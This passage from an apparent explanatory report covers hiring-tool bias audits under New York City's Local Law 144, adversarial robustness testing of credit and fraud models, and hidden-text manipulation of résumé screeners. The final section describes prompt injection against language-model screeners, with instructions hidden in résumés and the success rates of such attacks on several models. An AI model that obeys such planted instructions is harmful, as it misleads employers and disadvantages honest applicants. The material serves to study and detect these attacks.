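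The lower bound assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper bound assumes that it selected them all. For group B in the résumé screener, n is 4,000, s is 600 and x is 1,000, so the lower bound is 600/5,000, or 0.12, and the upper bound is 1,600/5,000, or 0.32. Dividing these by group A's known rate of 0.20 gives the impact ratios. The table also shows a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants split between the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, so that 400 belong to B.

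| Assumption about the 1,000 applicants | B's selection rate | B's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published figures | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| All belong to B, none selected | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| All belong to B, all selected | 0.32 | 1.60 |
| 400 belong to B, none selected | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 400 belong to B, all selected | 0.23 | 1.14 |

The screener could therefore be treating group B much worse than the published ratio of 0.75 suggests, or it could be favouring group B. Among the published audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. Under the milder assumption, 28% did.

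The 70% figure does not estimate how many ratios are really below 0.8, because it assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group and were all rejected. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely. They also doubt the milder assumption, because earlier research suggests that people who withhold their details differ from those who give them.

An employer could narrow the range without learning anyone's group, because it knows how many of the 1,000 it interviewed. If it interviewed 180, the worst case for group B is that all 180 belong to A and all 820 rejected applicants belong to B, for an impact ratio of 0.56. In the best case the reverse is true and the ratio is 1.06. The lower end is slightly below 0.60 because this calculation lets A's rate change too, but the range is half as wide. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report the selection rate among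 applicants of unknown group, which Local Law 144 doesn't require.

### Pooled and invented data

An audit may also reveal little about the employer that publishes it. Under the 2023 rule, a vendor can combine records from several employers that use its tool, and all of them can rely on the resulting audit. An employer that already uses the tool has to contribute its own records, but the rule sets no minimum share and doesn't require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs.

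Pooling results across employers can hide a gap in selection rates at one of them. Suppose the vendor combines the screener's results, which have an impact ratio of 0.75, with those of a larger employer that selects 4,000 of 20,000 applicants from each group. The combined selection rates are 20.0% for A and 19.2% for B, so both employers can post an impact ratio of 0.96.

Pooling employers' data can also create a gap between groups that no single employer has. Suppose one employer selects 30% of applicants from both groups and gets 8,000 applicants from A and 2,000 from B. Another selects 10% from both groups and gets 2,000 from A and 8,000 from B. Each employer has an impact ratio of 1, but the pooled selection rates are 26% for A and 14% for B, a ratio of 0.54.

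Readers usually can't tell how much pooling has taken place. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in different employers' reports. They thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all published some results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue.

Auditors can use test data, meaning anything other than records of the tool's real use, if there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP lets the auditor decide what counts as statistically significant and requires only an explanation of where the test data came from. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a standard random-number function, so the result had nothing to do with the tool. In another, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate. A third audit relied entirely on test data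 and showed every result as green on a colour-coded dashboard.

### Enforcement

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints, but applicants can't easily complain about a missing audit when they don't know whether the employer used a tool the law covers. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), who then ran DCWP, told the city council that the agency had received few complaints. Mayuga described it as "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and said it had received no new resources to fill the gap. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) knew of no enforcement action under the law.

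In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarises the findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached DCWP. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same material. DCWP had an enforcement workbook and could consult the city's technology office, but used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

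Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, warn employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) now has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. DCWP also has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, and WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

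Stricter enforcement would probably lead more employers to publish audits. It would do less to improve the audits' quality, because an employer can comply with the 2023 rule even with pooled data and a large share of applicants missing.

### How a firm can mislead an auditor

An employer can improve its audit result by choosing which records to hand over. DCWP allows it to limit the data to a particular region or period, though the audit should explain why. Suppose the screener assesses 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B each quarter, and its long-run selection rates remain 20% and 15%. The impact ratio will vary by chance, and in about a third of quarters it will be 0.8 or more, which passes the four-fifths rule. An employer that submits the best of four quarters has about an 80% chance of passing without changing the tool.

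A vendor can do something similar with models. It might train 20 versions that are about equally accurate, calculate each one's impact ratio on the same audit data, and submit the one with the best ratio. Gerchick and colleagues cite work that calls this "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with researchers who rerun an analysis until something is statistically significant. Searching for a less discriminatory model is a good idea, but the reported ratio is misleading if it comes from the data the vendor used to choose the model, because some of that model's advantage will be luck. An auditor can correct for this by measuring the chosen model on applicants the vendor hasn't seen, from a period the auditor chooses.

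The tool the auditor tests may also differ from the one the firm uses, even if nobody intends it to. A vendor may update its model a month after the audit, or an employer may raise the threshold in a busy season. A dishonest vendor could give the auditor an interface that connects to a fairer model, or to one that ignores names and addresses. An auditor who can only submit cases and read the answers has no direct way to detect the difference. The published summaries wouldn't help much, because they often lack a version number or anything else that would show whether the tool had changed.

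To check whether the audited model is the one the employer uses, an auditor can draw a random sample of real applicants from the employer's records, run their résumés through the audited model and compare the results with the original decisions. If the two models disagree about 5% of applicants, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. The auditor has to draw the sample, since a dishonest firm would pick cases that match. The method is less reliable for language models, which can give different answers to the same résumé on different days, and it only shows that the models matched at the time of the audit.

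### Access and independence

Auditors of hiring tools often have trouble getting the data they need. Most employers lease their tools, so they and their auditors usually can't inspect the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings. Local Law 144 places obligations on employers but not on vendors. It doesn't specify what access an auditor must have, and published audits rarely disclose what access the auditor had.

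Researchers have argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who could see inside a model could test its parts separately and might find, for example, that a list of women's colleges was lowering scores. Vendors worry about losing trade secrets. Under one proposal that Gerchick and colleagues discuss, the vendor would keep the model on its own computers and let the auditor run any test through an interface, without being able to copy the model. This would help the auditor explain a gap between groups, but to measure the gap, the auditor would still need the employer's threshold and each applicant's group.

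Under the rule's independence requirement, an auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. But the client still chooses the auditor, and DCWP keeps no list of approved ones. An auditor with a reputation for harsh reports could lose business, and a client who dislikes one auditor's methods can look for another. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor awarded "passes" even when group data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which it had failed anyone, but this doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient, since clients who failed might not have published their audits. Gerchick and colleagues suggest licensing auditors, preventing companies from shopping around for a favourable opinion, and paying rewards to people who find bias.

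### What limited audits are still good for

Before Local Law 144, the public had few figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups, and federal regulators would typically have needed a discrimination complaint to see them. Some of those figures are now on public websites, and Gerchick and colleagues could expose the audits' weaknesses only because the law made employers post them. Wright and colleagues are also critical, but they credit the law with creating a market for auditors and a place to try out methods.

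The audits also produce unwelcome results. More than half of those that Gerchick and colleagues collected had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, even though employers had several ways to avoid publishing. A low ratio gives the employer, a regulator or a rejected applicant a starting point for investigation, even if chance or pooling turns out to explain it.

A high ratio deserves much less confidence, and a limited audit that reports one can do harm. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version gave neither the number of applicants in each group nor the number missing. Nobody yet knows whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring. Wright and colleagues think the question can't be answered as long as outsiders can't tell which employers use the tools.

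Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. People would then no longer have to search company websites for audits, and employers could not quietly overwrite old results. But employers would still decide for themselves which tools the law covers. To settle that question, the city would have to make them declare every tool that scores or ranks applicants, including those they consider exempt.

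## How is a decision system tested against deliberate manipulation?

Before trying to manipulate a system, a robustness tester writes down a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides this into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For example, if a lender scores loan applications, the people it would refuse want to be approved, so the tester looks for changes that turn a refusal into an approval and can ignore changes that do the reverse.

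An attacker with white-box access knows the model and all its parameters, while one with black-box access doesn't. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how any defence works. A firm may still keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, if it can replace the secret easily and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Few borrowers will see a lender's model, but a broker who submits hundreds of applications can learn a lot about it, and a white-box test covers that broker too.

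The attacker's capabilities are harder to define. Image researchers usually let an attacker change each pixel by no more than a small amount, ε, because such a change doesn't alter what the picture shows. Loan applications have no such natural limit. A borrower can overstate their income by any amount, although a bigger lie is more likely to prompt a request for payslips.

### Searching for a change that flips the decision

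A tester has to search directly for inputs that make the system fail, as an attacker would. Random errors make a poor test because they can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the search as an optimisation problem:

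maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here x is the application, y is the correct answer, θ stands for the model's parameters, δ is the change to the application and S is the set of changes the threat model allows. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The tester looks for the allowed change that makes the model most wrong.

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient, ∇L, shows how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each field. PGD moves every field a small step, α, in the direction that increases the loss. If a step takes the application outside the allowed set, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point, which is the projection, Π:

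x_next = Π[ x_now + α × sign(∇L) ]

The tester repeats this, often dozens of times and from several random starting points, and then checks whether the decision has changed.

A linear model shows what the search does. Suppose the lender puts income, existing debt and years in the current job on scales from 0 to 1, calculates

score = 0.8 × income − 0.5 × debt + 0.3 × years in job

and approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. An applicant with values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.38. The threat model lets each field move by 0.1, and the tester uses steps of 0.04. Each step raises income and years in job and lowers debt, which adds 0.064 to the score. After two steps the score is 0.508, so the decision has flipped. A third step would move each field by 0.12 in total, so PGD cuts the changes back to 0.1, and the score ends at 0.54.

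No allowed change can do better. The largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs:

0.1 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.16

Applicants can get approved by changing their application if they fall short of the threshold by no more than 0.16, the largest possible shift in the score. If the lender takes the debt figure from a credit bureau, the applicant can't change it, and the largest shift falls to 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.11. The applicant who scored 0.38 could then reach only 0.49 and would still be refused.

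### Attacks found and guarantees proved

For the linear model, one calculation finds the best attack and proves that no better one exists. With a neural network, finding an attack and proving that none exists are separate tasks. PGD can find an attack, but it may also miss one that exists. A certified guarantee proves that no change within the stated limit alters the decision.

Certifiers usually can't calculate a network's worst case exactly, so they calculate a bound that is certain to be at least as bad. One simple method tracks the range of values each part of the network could take. Suppose the linear score, s, lies between 0.34 and 0.66, and a network adds two parts, max(s − 0.5, 0) and max(0.5 − s, 0). Each part can reach 0.16, so the method gives a maximum of 0.32. The true maximum is 0.16, because the two parts can't both be positive. If the decision changed at 0.2, no attack would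 exist, but this method couldn't prove it.

A tester who uses both approaches gets a range for the number of vulnerable decisions. If PGD flips 25 of 100 decisions and a certifier proves another 50 safe, between 25 and 50 are vulnerable.

A certificate covers only input changes within its limit. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" against certified image models. Attacks of this kind make changes that exceed the limit but still look natural to a person, so they succeed without disproving the certificate. Likewise, a lender's certificate for income changes of up to $5,000 doesn't cover a borrower who overstates their income by $20,000.

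### Why tested defences kept failing

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers have spent more than a decade proposing defences for image models and then breaking them. One team evaded ten methods of detecting attacks. Another examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and got around the seven that relied on obscuring the model's gradients. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke thirteen more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though their designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

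Many of these defences stopped the test from working without making the model harder to fool, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Suppose the lender in the example sorts each field into bands before scoring it. A tiny change in income now usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no changes. But a larger change can still move a borrower into the next band and change the score. An attacker who knows about the bands can run PGD on the unbanded score and use the changes it finds.

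*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends building the adaptive attack after the defence is complete, and combining attacks input by input. If two attacks each flip 30% of decisions, but on entirely different applications, the system is vulnerable on 60% of applications, while reporting either attack alone would show only 30%.

One way to check for a faulty test is to remove the limit on how much the attacker can change the input. An attacker who can replace the whole image should always succeed, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of models that read marks on ballots, reports that one model still had an apparent robustness of 16% under an attack with no effective limit. The attack was failing because of gradient masking.

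Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Later work has partly automated them. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that assembles an attack for each defence from reusable parts. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more successful attacks than AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), AI agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises and 37% of real ones. Current models are much more capable than the ones those agents used, so a firm shouldn't assume that attackers lack the skill to design an adaptive attack.

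### Adversarial training and the image benchmarks

Adversarial training has held up better than most defences. At each stage of training, the engineer attacks the training examples and then adjusts the model to give the right answers on the altered versions. Mądry and colleagues write this as choosing θ to minimise the average of the worst-case loss:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

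If this worst-case loss were close to zero, no allowed attack would work. But PGD only estimates the maximum, and running it on every example takes a lot of computation. Faster versions take a single step, but training with them can collapse, producing a model that resists the single-step attack but not a stronger one. One such method failed in about half its runs until the researchers added a safeguard, according to *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026).

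RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image models with AutoAttack. It also accepts adaptive attacks, in case new defences have become tuned to the standard ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones.

| | CIFAR-10, pixels may change by 8 | ImageNet, pixels may change by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary model, unaltered images | 99.5% | 91.0% |
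| Most robust model, unaltered images | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Most robust model, under attack | 75.3% | 62.1% |

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has improved since 2017, when the best result from Mądry and colleagues was 46%. But the top model still misclassifies a quarter of slightly altered photographs. It also misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered ones, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. Part of that difference comes from the design of the networks. When Bunzel matched each robust model to an ordinary one with the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

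The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% on CIFAR-10 for a defence that uses randomness, but it used a different test protocol, so the figure isn't directly comparable. The top leaderboard models use MeanSparse, a method that removes small variations inside the network. When its developers attacked it adaptively on a small network (*MeanSparse*, 2024), accuracy was 51.6% without the method and 53.6% or 55.3% with it, depending on the setting, so a modest improvement survived.

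### Credit and fraud records

Records in a table differ from images in ways that can make a standard test meaningless. A loan record may contain fields that the borrower can't alter, such as an entry from a credit bureau, and fields that have to agree with one another. For a loan of P dollars at a monthly interest rate of r over t months, the monthly instalment has to be

P × r(1 + r)^t / [ (1 + r)^t − 1 ]

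A $10,000 loan at 1% a month for 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If PGD reduces the loan to $9,000 without changing the instalment, it produces an impossible record, which a simple check would reject before it reached the model.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the handling of such records affects a test. They used four public datasets: Lending Club loans, two sets of real payments and one of simulated card payments. They ran several versions of a PGD-style attack on the same neural network. In one, they let the attack change anything and discarded the impossible records afterwards. In another, they repaired the record after every step, for instance by recalculating the instalment. In a third, they repaired the records and froze the fields an attacker couldn't change. The table gives the average number of valid records whose decision flipped.

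| How the test handled impossible records | Lending Club loans | IEEE-CIS online payments | Sparkov simulated payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded them afterwards | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Repaired them at every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repaired them and froze fixed fields | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

A lender that discarded the impossible records would have found about 4 successful attacks in a test set of roughly 27,000 loans, and might have concluded that its model was safe. An attack method that kept the records valid produced over 2,800 successful attacks on the same model, with the same limit on changes.

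Freezing fields increased the number of successful attacks for loans. The total number of flips was about 2,830 with or without the freeze, but without it about a quarter of them broke some rule that the repair step didn't cover, and so didn't count as successful. On the IEEE-CIS payments, freezing fields nearly eliminated successful attacks because the model relied mostly on information that a fraudster can't edit.

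On IEEE-CIS, the unrestricted attack badly damaged the model's ability to rank frauds above legitimate payments, but the realistic attack barely affected it. This result is an exception to a rule of thumb from image research. Carlini and colleagues thought that a model vulnerable to small unrestricted changes would almost certainly be vulnerable to realistic attacks too.

These counts include flips in both directions, although no borrower would change an application to look riskier. The attack could also never switch a category, whereas a real fraudster could use a different card. At most, it could change "Visa" from 1 to 0.9 and "Mastercard" from 0 to 0.1, and the repair step turned that back into Visa.

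### Rare frauds and tree-based models

In one FraudBench dataset, only 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, so a model that called every payment legitimate would be 99.83% accurate but catch no fraud. Zeng and colleagues therefore use the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which reflects what share of flagged payments are fraudulent as the model flags more. A model that ranks every fraudulent payment above every legitimate one scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the fraction of payments that are fraudulent.

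For the Lending Club loans, where 20% of borrowers defaulted, the neural network scored 0.308 on unaltered records and 0.105 under attack. A random ranking would score about 0.20, so the attack had nearly reversed the model's ranking. Results are also unstable when positives are rare. Zeng and colleagues tested on small random samples, so each test on the dataset with 0.17% fraud included only about ten frauds, and the score on unaltered records varied widely between runs.

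Many lenders and payment companies use models built from decision trees, which apply a series of tests, such as whether income is above $40,000. The models' scores change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient, and projected gradient descent (PGD) can't find a successful attack. A careless tester could mistake that failure for robustness. Black-box attacks avoid the problem by trying changes to the input and keeping the ones that help the attacker.

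The choice of attack matters a lot. On the dataset with the fewest frauds, a tree-based model scored 0.774 under one black-box attack, Square Attack, and 0.002 under another, HopSkipJump. The comparison isn't quite fair, because HopSkipJump looks for the smallest change that flips a decision, with no fixed limit on its size. Still, a tester who ran only Square Attack would have missed the model's weakness to HopSkipJump.

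The handling of impossible records can also change which model looks most robust. When Zeng and colleagues tested models with Square Attack on the IEEE-CIS dataset and kept every altered record, the neural network ranked first and the tree-based model last. When they discarded the impossible records, the order reversed. A firm using this test to choose between the two models could have picked either one, depending on how it handled those records.

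### Training a credit model against attacks

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model against one kind of attack protects it against others. They used 396,030 Lending Club loans and trained three kinds of model. The attacks could change six fields: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit balance, share of revolving credit in use, loan purpose and postcode.

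The researchers used PGD, a one-step version of PGD, and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the decision changes. They also used salt-and-pepper noise, which pushes some values to their extremes without using gradients. For adversarial training, they mixed 80% ordinary records with 20% attacked ones. The table gives AUC scores for a transformer, a type of neural network. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen defaulted one.

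| Training data | Unaltered test | PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With PGD attacks | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| With salt-and-pepper noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| With a mixture of attacks | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training against either PGD or salt-and-pepper noise did not improve resistance to the other. Training on the mixture worked about as well as the best specialised training in each column, with almost no loss on unaltered records. The same pattern appeared in data from another lender, Prosper.

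The AUC understates the damage that the DeepFool attack did to the ordinary model. The AUC fell from 0.905 to 0.856, but the share of defaulting borrowers that the model caught, which would matter more to a lender, fell from 76% to 51%.

The scores of 0.976 and 0.979 are better than the model's score on unaltered records. Niewzwaag and colleagues attribute this to the attack's fixed size, which leaves a recognisable trace. Because the attack altered only the applications of people who went on to default, the model could use the trace to identify them. In real lending, people who would repay also exaggerate their incomes, so a model that had learned to treat exaggeration as a sign of default would do worse than these figures suggest.

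The choice of fields the attack could change is also debatable. It could change revolving balances, but lenders usually get these from a credit bureau, and Zeng and colleagues treat bureau records as fixed. It could also change the debt-to-income ratio without changing income, although the ratio depends on income. The limit of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation for Zeng and colleagues, but for Niewzwaag and colleagues it is a tenth of a field's whole range, which is usually much more. Neither limit measures how hard it would be for a borrower to make the change or how likely the lender would be to notice.

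Zeng and colleagues also found adversarial training useful. Under their realistic attack, it raised the neural network's PR-AUC on Lending Club loans from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the undefended model's score on unaltered records. It helped less on the two payment datasets where they ran that attack. A simpler defence, cutting off any value more than three standard deviations from the average, made no difference on the loans and lowered the scores on the payments. The attack moved values so little that few would have looked extreme.

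### How impossible records distort a score

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) introduces AURORA, a tool that gives less weight to attacks that rely on implausible records. The case study is about detecting intrusions in network traffic records, so its numbers don't carry over to credit. However, the model is tree-based, and the problem with impossible records is the same.

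Silva and colleagues tested attacks on 1,000 records. The HopSkipJump attack flipped 81.8% of the predictions when its changes were unrestricted. But it put values as high as 247,739 in fields that can only be 0 or 1, and the figure fell to 0.12% after AURORA discounted the implausible records. When the researchers made HopSkipJump's records satisfy the rules for valid data, it flipped 42.9%. Another attack, designed to follow those rules from the start, flipped 89.2% in less than a fifth of a second.

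The 81.8% figure overstates what HopSkipJump could really do. But 0.12% is far too low an estimate of the model's vulnerability, because discounting bad attacks afterwards doesn't reveal the good ones that the tester never tried.

AURORA combines its results into a score from 0 to 100, where higher is more robust:

score = 100 − (targeted success rate + flip rate + relative loss of accuracy) / 3

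The first two rates are discounted for implausible records. In the worst case, under attacks that obeyed the rules, the model lost 84.5, 89.2 and 88.6 points on the three measures and scored 13, which AURORA labels "not robust". Under attacks that ignored the rules, the same model scored 73, or "robust". Averaging over all the attacks raised the two scores to 65 and 83. The score of 13 matters most to a firm because an attacker will use whichever attack works.

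### What a pass does not cover

A pass covers only the attacks the tester tried, within the limits the tester set. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten image models against several types of small change and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between types. The differences can be larger for decisions about people. A test that changes numbers by a tenth doesn't show whether the system can withstand hidden text in a résumé, a forged payslip or a borrowed identity.

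Ordinary changes in the data can also cause a model that passes a robustness test to fail. The test examines records close to existing ones and assumes that the correct answer stays the same. In a recession, a borrower with an unchanged application may become much more likely to default. The test would miss this because it only varies the application.

A system can also be stable and unfair. If the lender subtracted 0.4 from the score of everyone in a particular neighbourhood, and applicants couldn't disguise where they lived, the largest possible shift would still be 0.16. Fewer people from that neighbourhood would be close enough to the threshold to manipulate their way past it, so the test might produce fewer successful attacks. Adversarial training doesn't correct this unfairness, and it can protect some groups better than others.

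## How do people manipulate automated hiring, and would testing catch it?

Some job applicants hide an instruction in their résumé telling the language model that screens it to recommend them. Far more hide extra skills or experience. Laboratory tests of résumé screeners usually assume the hidden text is an instruction, and a test designed around instructions won't detect hidden skills or experience.

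The best evidence comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which searched 196,682 real résumés for text that software can read but people can't see. The recruitment software company hireEZ supplied the résumés after removing names and contact details. A product that matches applicants to jobs was the source of 83,277 résumés, dated July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from applicant tracking systems, where employers store applications, and go back to July 2019.

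### How common hidden text is

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for hidden text. The first looks for text that is tiny, almost the same colour as its background or nearly without ink, then uses a language model to assess whether it looks like deliberate manipulation. The second uses a model to compare a picture of each page with the text extracted from the file and identify anything that appears only in the text. The researchers ran both on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand.

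| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| First detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

These checks suggest that about 86% of the first detector's flags and about 93% of the second's are correct. The first costs less than a hundredth as much to run, so the researchers used it for the full count. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

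Zhang and colleagues call this a lower bound because the detector may miss some cases. However, it also raises false alarms, and removing those would reduce the estimate to about 0.9%. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no hidden text, but a sample that small can't rule out hidden text in as many as 3% of all unflagged résumés. The true share could therefore be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

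Companies' estimates also vary. According to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), the hiring platform Greenhouse found tricks in 1% of résumés in the first half of 2025, while the staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI. Some of that 10% may be innocent, since Zhang and colleagues found that decorative lettering and leftovers from file conversion often look like hidden text.

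In the tracking-system data, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The share also fell in the matching product, from about 1.5% to 1.0%. These declines do not match the paper's own abstract, which states that prevalence has increased over the past one to two years. The number of manipulated résumés in the matching product still grew, because total applications grew faster than the share fell.

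The practice predates screening by language models. Some of the 2019 résumés contained hidden skills, probably aimed at keyword searches, and Fortune (2024) described applicants bringing back an old white-font trick.

### Which applicants do it

The detector's flag rates differed only modestly between kinds of applicant. In the matching data, it flagged 1.26% of people with master's degrees and 1.07% of those with bachelor's degrees, and the tracking-system data showed a similar gap. The rate for people with PhDs was about 0.6% in both, but that is based on only 12 cases. Applicants with entry-level or executive job titles had above-average rates, and managers had the lowest. The rate was also low, around 0.8%, for people with more than 20 years' experience.

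Applicants in Asia and Europe had somewhat higher rates (1.29% and 1.23% in the matching data) than those in North America (1.01%). Technology workers accounted for the most cases, mainly because so many of them applied.

Differences this small could come partly from the detector. If one group more often uses résumé templates that cause false alarms, its members will look more dishonest than they are. An employer has no good reason to use these figures to decide whom to suspect.

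### Why reviewers and tests miss it

Of the flagged résumés, 90.5% in the matching data and 95.7% in the tracking-system data contained no explicit instruction. The hidden text was most often a list of skills. Other applicants hid work experience, certificates or requirements copied from the job advertisement. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), an account of the study from Duke University, the university of one of the researchers, wrongly describes the hidden text as "concealed instructions".

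If the hypothetical employer's 11,000 applications followed the same pattern, about 110 would contain hidden text, and only about eight of those would contain an instruction.

A recruiter who reads the printed page can't see this hidden text. A PDF file stores each character with its colour, size and position, but software that extracts the text usually keeps only the characters, so the model receives words that are invisible to the recruiter. The Star describes a British recruiter, Louis Taylor, who found a hidden instruction only because he had turned all the text in the résumé black.

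A test set made only of explicit instructions misses a different kind of manipulation. A model that ignores every instruction will get a perfect score, but it may still give an applicant credit for a hidden list of programming languages.

Detectors designed to find instructions fail in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One detector found only seven of the 100, and another found only five. The third found 87 but also flagged nearly all the honest résumés. All three examine only the wording, which is the same whether a list of skills is hidden or visible.

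A better test would score each résumé twice, once using all the text in the file and once using only the text that appears on the page. If the scores differ by more than the model's usual variation, hidden text is probably affecting the first score. The tester wouldn't need to guess what applicants might hide.

### Does it work?

Nobody has measured how often hidden text gets real applicants an interview. Zhang and colleagues had no records of hiring decisions. One graduate told reporters that she got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts, but reporters are more likely to hear from people for whom the trick worked. ManpowerGroup, which has an interest in discouraging the practice, is also a source. Its head of data analytics, Max Leaming, told The Independent that the odds of success were reasonable two years earlier and had since become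 "incredibly slim".

Laboratory results depend heavily on the model and the kind of text. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, matched real professional profiles to job advertisements and added four kinds of manipulation to 150 pairs. They counted an attack as successful if the model raised its rating of the candidate. The table shows success rates for some of the models, all of which are now old.

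| Hidden text | GPT-4o Mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to rate the candidate highly | 12.6% | 39.0% | 8.1% | 82.6% |
| Invented work experience | 40.0% | 28.9% | 19.2% | 99.6% |
| Keywords from the job advertisement | 6.6% | 13.5% | 8.3% | 82.4% |
| False changes to the job's requirements | 97.5% | 33.0% | 50.8% | 99.5% |

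Real applicants hide skills more than anything else, yet such keywords were the least effective method in 10 of the 12 model settings Mu and colleagues tested. Applicants may be using an old trick that no longer works well, or the trick may still work on commercial systems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many of these systems first sort a résumé into fields, such as skills and education, and match those against the job. Such a system would count a hidden skill and might discard a hidden instruction before any language model judged the applicant. An employer therefore has to test the whole system, including the software that extracts the text.

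### What happens when many applicants do it

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how the benefit of a trick changes as more applicants use it. They asked two models to rank ten made-up résumés for an IT support job. In one experiment, all ten candidates had five years' experience. The researchers added no qualifications to the résumés, but gave some of them a sentence of self-praise or a sentence instructing the model to rank the candidate first.

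When only one résumé contained the self-praise, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked it 4.2 places higher on average. GPT-4o-mini ranked it only 0.6 places higher, but 2.4 places higher when the added sentence was an instruction. The gains shrank as more résumés included the added text, and with DeepSeek they approached zero once about 80% of résumés had it.

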